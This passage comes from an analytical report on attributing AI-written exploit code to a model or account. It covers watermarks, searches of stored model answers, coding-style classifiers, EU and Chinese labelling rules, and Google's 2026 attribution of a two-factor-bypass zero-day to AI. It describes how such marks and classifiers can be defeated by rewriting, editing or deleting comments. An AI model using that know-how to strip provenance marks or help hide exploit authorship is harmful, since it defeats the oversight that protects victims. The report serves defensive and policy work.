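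The EU favours open detectors for AI-written text. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) calls for publicly available detection standards and tools that ideally run on the user's own device, where a provider can't limit queries. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts for plain text, where watermarks are less reliable.

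PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that these experts include police, journalists and independent researchers. It doesn't list commercial incident-response firms, which often recover exploits first. Providers must also delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, which protects confidential evidence but could make it harder to notice someone testing successive altered versions.

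A restricted detector seems the better choice for exploit code, because far fewer people need to know which model wrote a piece of malware than may want to know whether a video is real. An accused person would still need a way to challenge the result, perhaps through an independent expert with access to the detector.

### Searching a provider's stored answers

A provider that has kept its models' answers can search them for the exploit. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the EU code lists two optional methods for this. Logging records each piece of content the model generates. Fingerprinting reduces the content to a short descriptor that can still match after someone edits the content.

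Neither method changes the code, so neither can break a program or needs room in the code for an account number. Both also work on predictable code, which can hardly carry a watermark. A match in a full log also leads to the surrounding conversation, which is much better evidence of what the user wanted than an account number hidden in the script.

The main weakness of a log search is that it works only until the provider deletes the model's response, whereas a watermark lasts as long as the code does. A log search also can't cover customers whose data the provider never kept, or anyone running an open-weight model.

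Searching a large set of stored answers for exploit code can produce false matches. If unrelated code matched by chance once in a billion comparisons, searching 10 billion answers would give about ten false matches. Common code makes this worse, because thousands of people may receive nearly the same loop. A long exploit for an obscure flaw should be more distinctive. Even then, the user may have pasted in someone else's exploit and asked the model to explain it, so an investigator has to read the conversation as well as the matching lines.

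Providers can also start from an account's activity, before anyone has recovered an exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. This approach needs no watermark, but only the provider that receives the prompts can use it.

### The exploit that Google attributed to AI

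On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It also required a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

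Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It gave several reasons:

- The script contained many docstrings, which are notes in the code that explain what each part does. They read like teaching material.
- One of the notes gave a made-up CVSS score, the standard rating of how severe a flaw is.
- The script had the tidy format of a textbook example, with detailed help menus and a neat section for coloured text.
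- The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic. Its developer had written in an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Google argues that traditional scanners tend to miss such flaws, while advanced models are good at spotting them.

The first three points are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script. The invented severity score is especially strong evidence, since a criminal has little reason to add one to a private tool. The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker, because people find logic mistakes too, and a person could have found this one and then asked a model to write the script. Google also doesn't report how often exploits written by people have the same features, so readers can't turn its "high confidence" into a probability.

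Google didn't think the attackers had used its own model, Gemini. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that the team also considered Claude Mythos unlikely. The published findings therefore don't identify a model or an account. This was a favourable case for tracing, because Google had readable source code with its comments intact. Deleting the comments would have removed much of the evidence.

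### Coding style and accidental traces

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of judgement by training classifiers on code written by people and by models. These classifiers need no help from the provider and work on code without a watermark. But Choi and colleagues warn that the classifiers become less accurate as models write more like people, and that light editing can defeat them. Such classifiers also usually detect only whether a model wrote the code, not which one.

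Identifying the particular model is even harder. Models can have similar coding styles because they were trained on similar code, or because one was trained on another's output. A user can also ask for a different style. Ning and colleagues consider existing detectors of AI-written content ineffective in practice, and note that OpenAI withdrew its own because its accuracy was only about 26%.

Attackers sometimes leave clearer traces by accident. Google found an example in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in the code identified certain blocks that did nothing. The attackers had probably asked a model for filler to disguise the harmful parts, and the model had added the comments.

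Another program, PROMPTSPY, contained a complete prompt and sent requests to a named Gemini model as it ran. This proves that the malware uses Gemini, but not that Gemini wrote it. Such a program also needs an API key, which the provider could trace to an account. However, PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its keys remotely, and a key may be stolen.

| Method | What it can identify | Needs the provider's help | Main weakness |
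|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A model, or an account if the payload is long enough | Usually | Rewriting can remove it |
| Search of stored answers | An account and its conversation | Yes | Providers delete the records |
| Coding style | Probably AI-written, rarely which model | No | Unknown error rate, easy to disguise |
| Accidental traces | Sometimes a model or an API key | Only to look up the account | Depends on the attacker's carelessness |

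### Privacy for ordinary programmers

MCGMark marks all the code a model writes, so nearly everyone whose code carried an account number would be innocent. Any government that obtained the watermark key and the customer list could identify someone who used a model to write a tool for evading censorship and published it under a false name.

If each user's number were fixed, anyone with access to the detector could link all of a person's code, even without the customer list. If one file had her real name on it, they could also identify her anonymous work. The provider could prevent this by using a new random number for every session and privately recording which account each number belonged to. But if 1.2 billion users each had ten sessions a week, the provider would need 624 billion numbers a year. The mark would then take 40 bits instead of 31, making it harder to fit into a short program.

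A mark that identifies only the provider or model exposes ordinary programmers much less than one that identifies the account. Police can use it to find the right company, which can then search its logs for the code. Once the logs were gone, police could no longer trace the code to an account. That limitation seems acceptable for now, because nobody has shown that an account number can survive reliably in short, edited exploits, and putting one in everyone's code would definitely expose ordinary programmers.

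The European Commission's guidelines also favour marks without personal information. They say marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A provider would probably need a separate justification under data protection law to add account numbers for security reasons.

Chinese officials put more weight on tracing people. Yu, who heads the technology bureau of China's internet regulator, argues that labels help establish who generated a piece of content and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

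### What providers mark and what the law requires

At least one large provider, Anthropic, watermarks code today, but the watermark is weak and does not identify the user. It could help show that Claude wrote a long script with many comments, but probably not a short exploit with no comments. Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no deployed watermark met the need to attribute code to a model. No large provider appears to have announced a watermark that puts account numbers in code.

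AIIM's *Understanding AI Marks* reports that Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice on Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, that article has required providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty. The exclusion covers anything in a programming or scripting language that a computer is meant to run, and can include comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the article is meant to prevent people from being deceived about what they see and hear, whereas code is for machines. The code of practice has the same scope as the article, so signing it creates no duty to mark source code.

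If an attacker asks for an exploit and gets a script with a long explanation, the provider has to mark the explanation but not the script. The attacker will probably leave only the script on the victim's computer. The provider also doesn't have to mark an agent's web requests and similar actions when people aren't meant to see them directly.

Providers that sign the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared detection service. This could help investigators who don't know which company to ask, but only if the provider has chosen to watermark software code as well as text.

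China's rules are less clear about code. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes "or other information", which could include code but doesn't name it. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives a similar list from the accompanying technical standard, also without naming code.

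The Measures require a hidden label in the file's header, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The provider might be able to look up the user from that number, much as it could with a new watermark number for each session. The Measures also forbid people to forge or maliciously remove labels. But an ordinary source-code file has no header to hold the label, and the Measures only encourage providers to add watermarks to the content itself.
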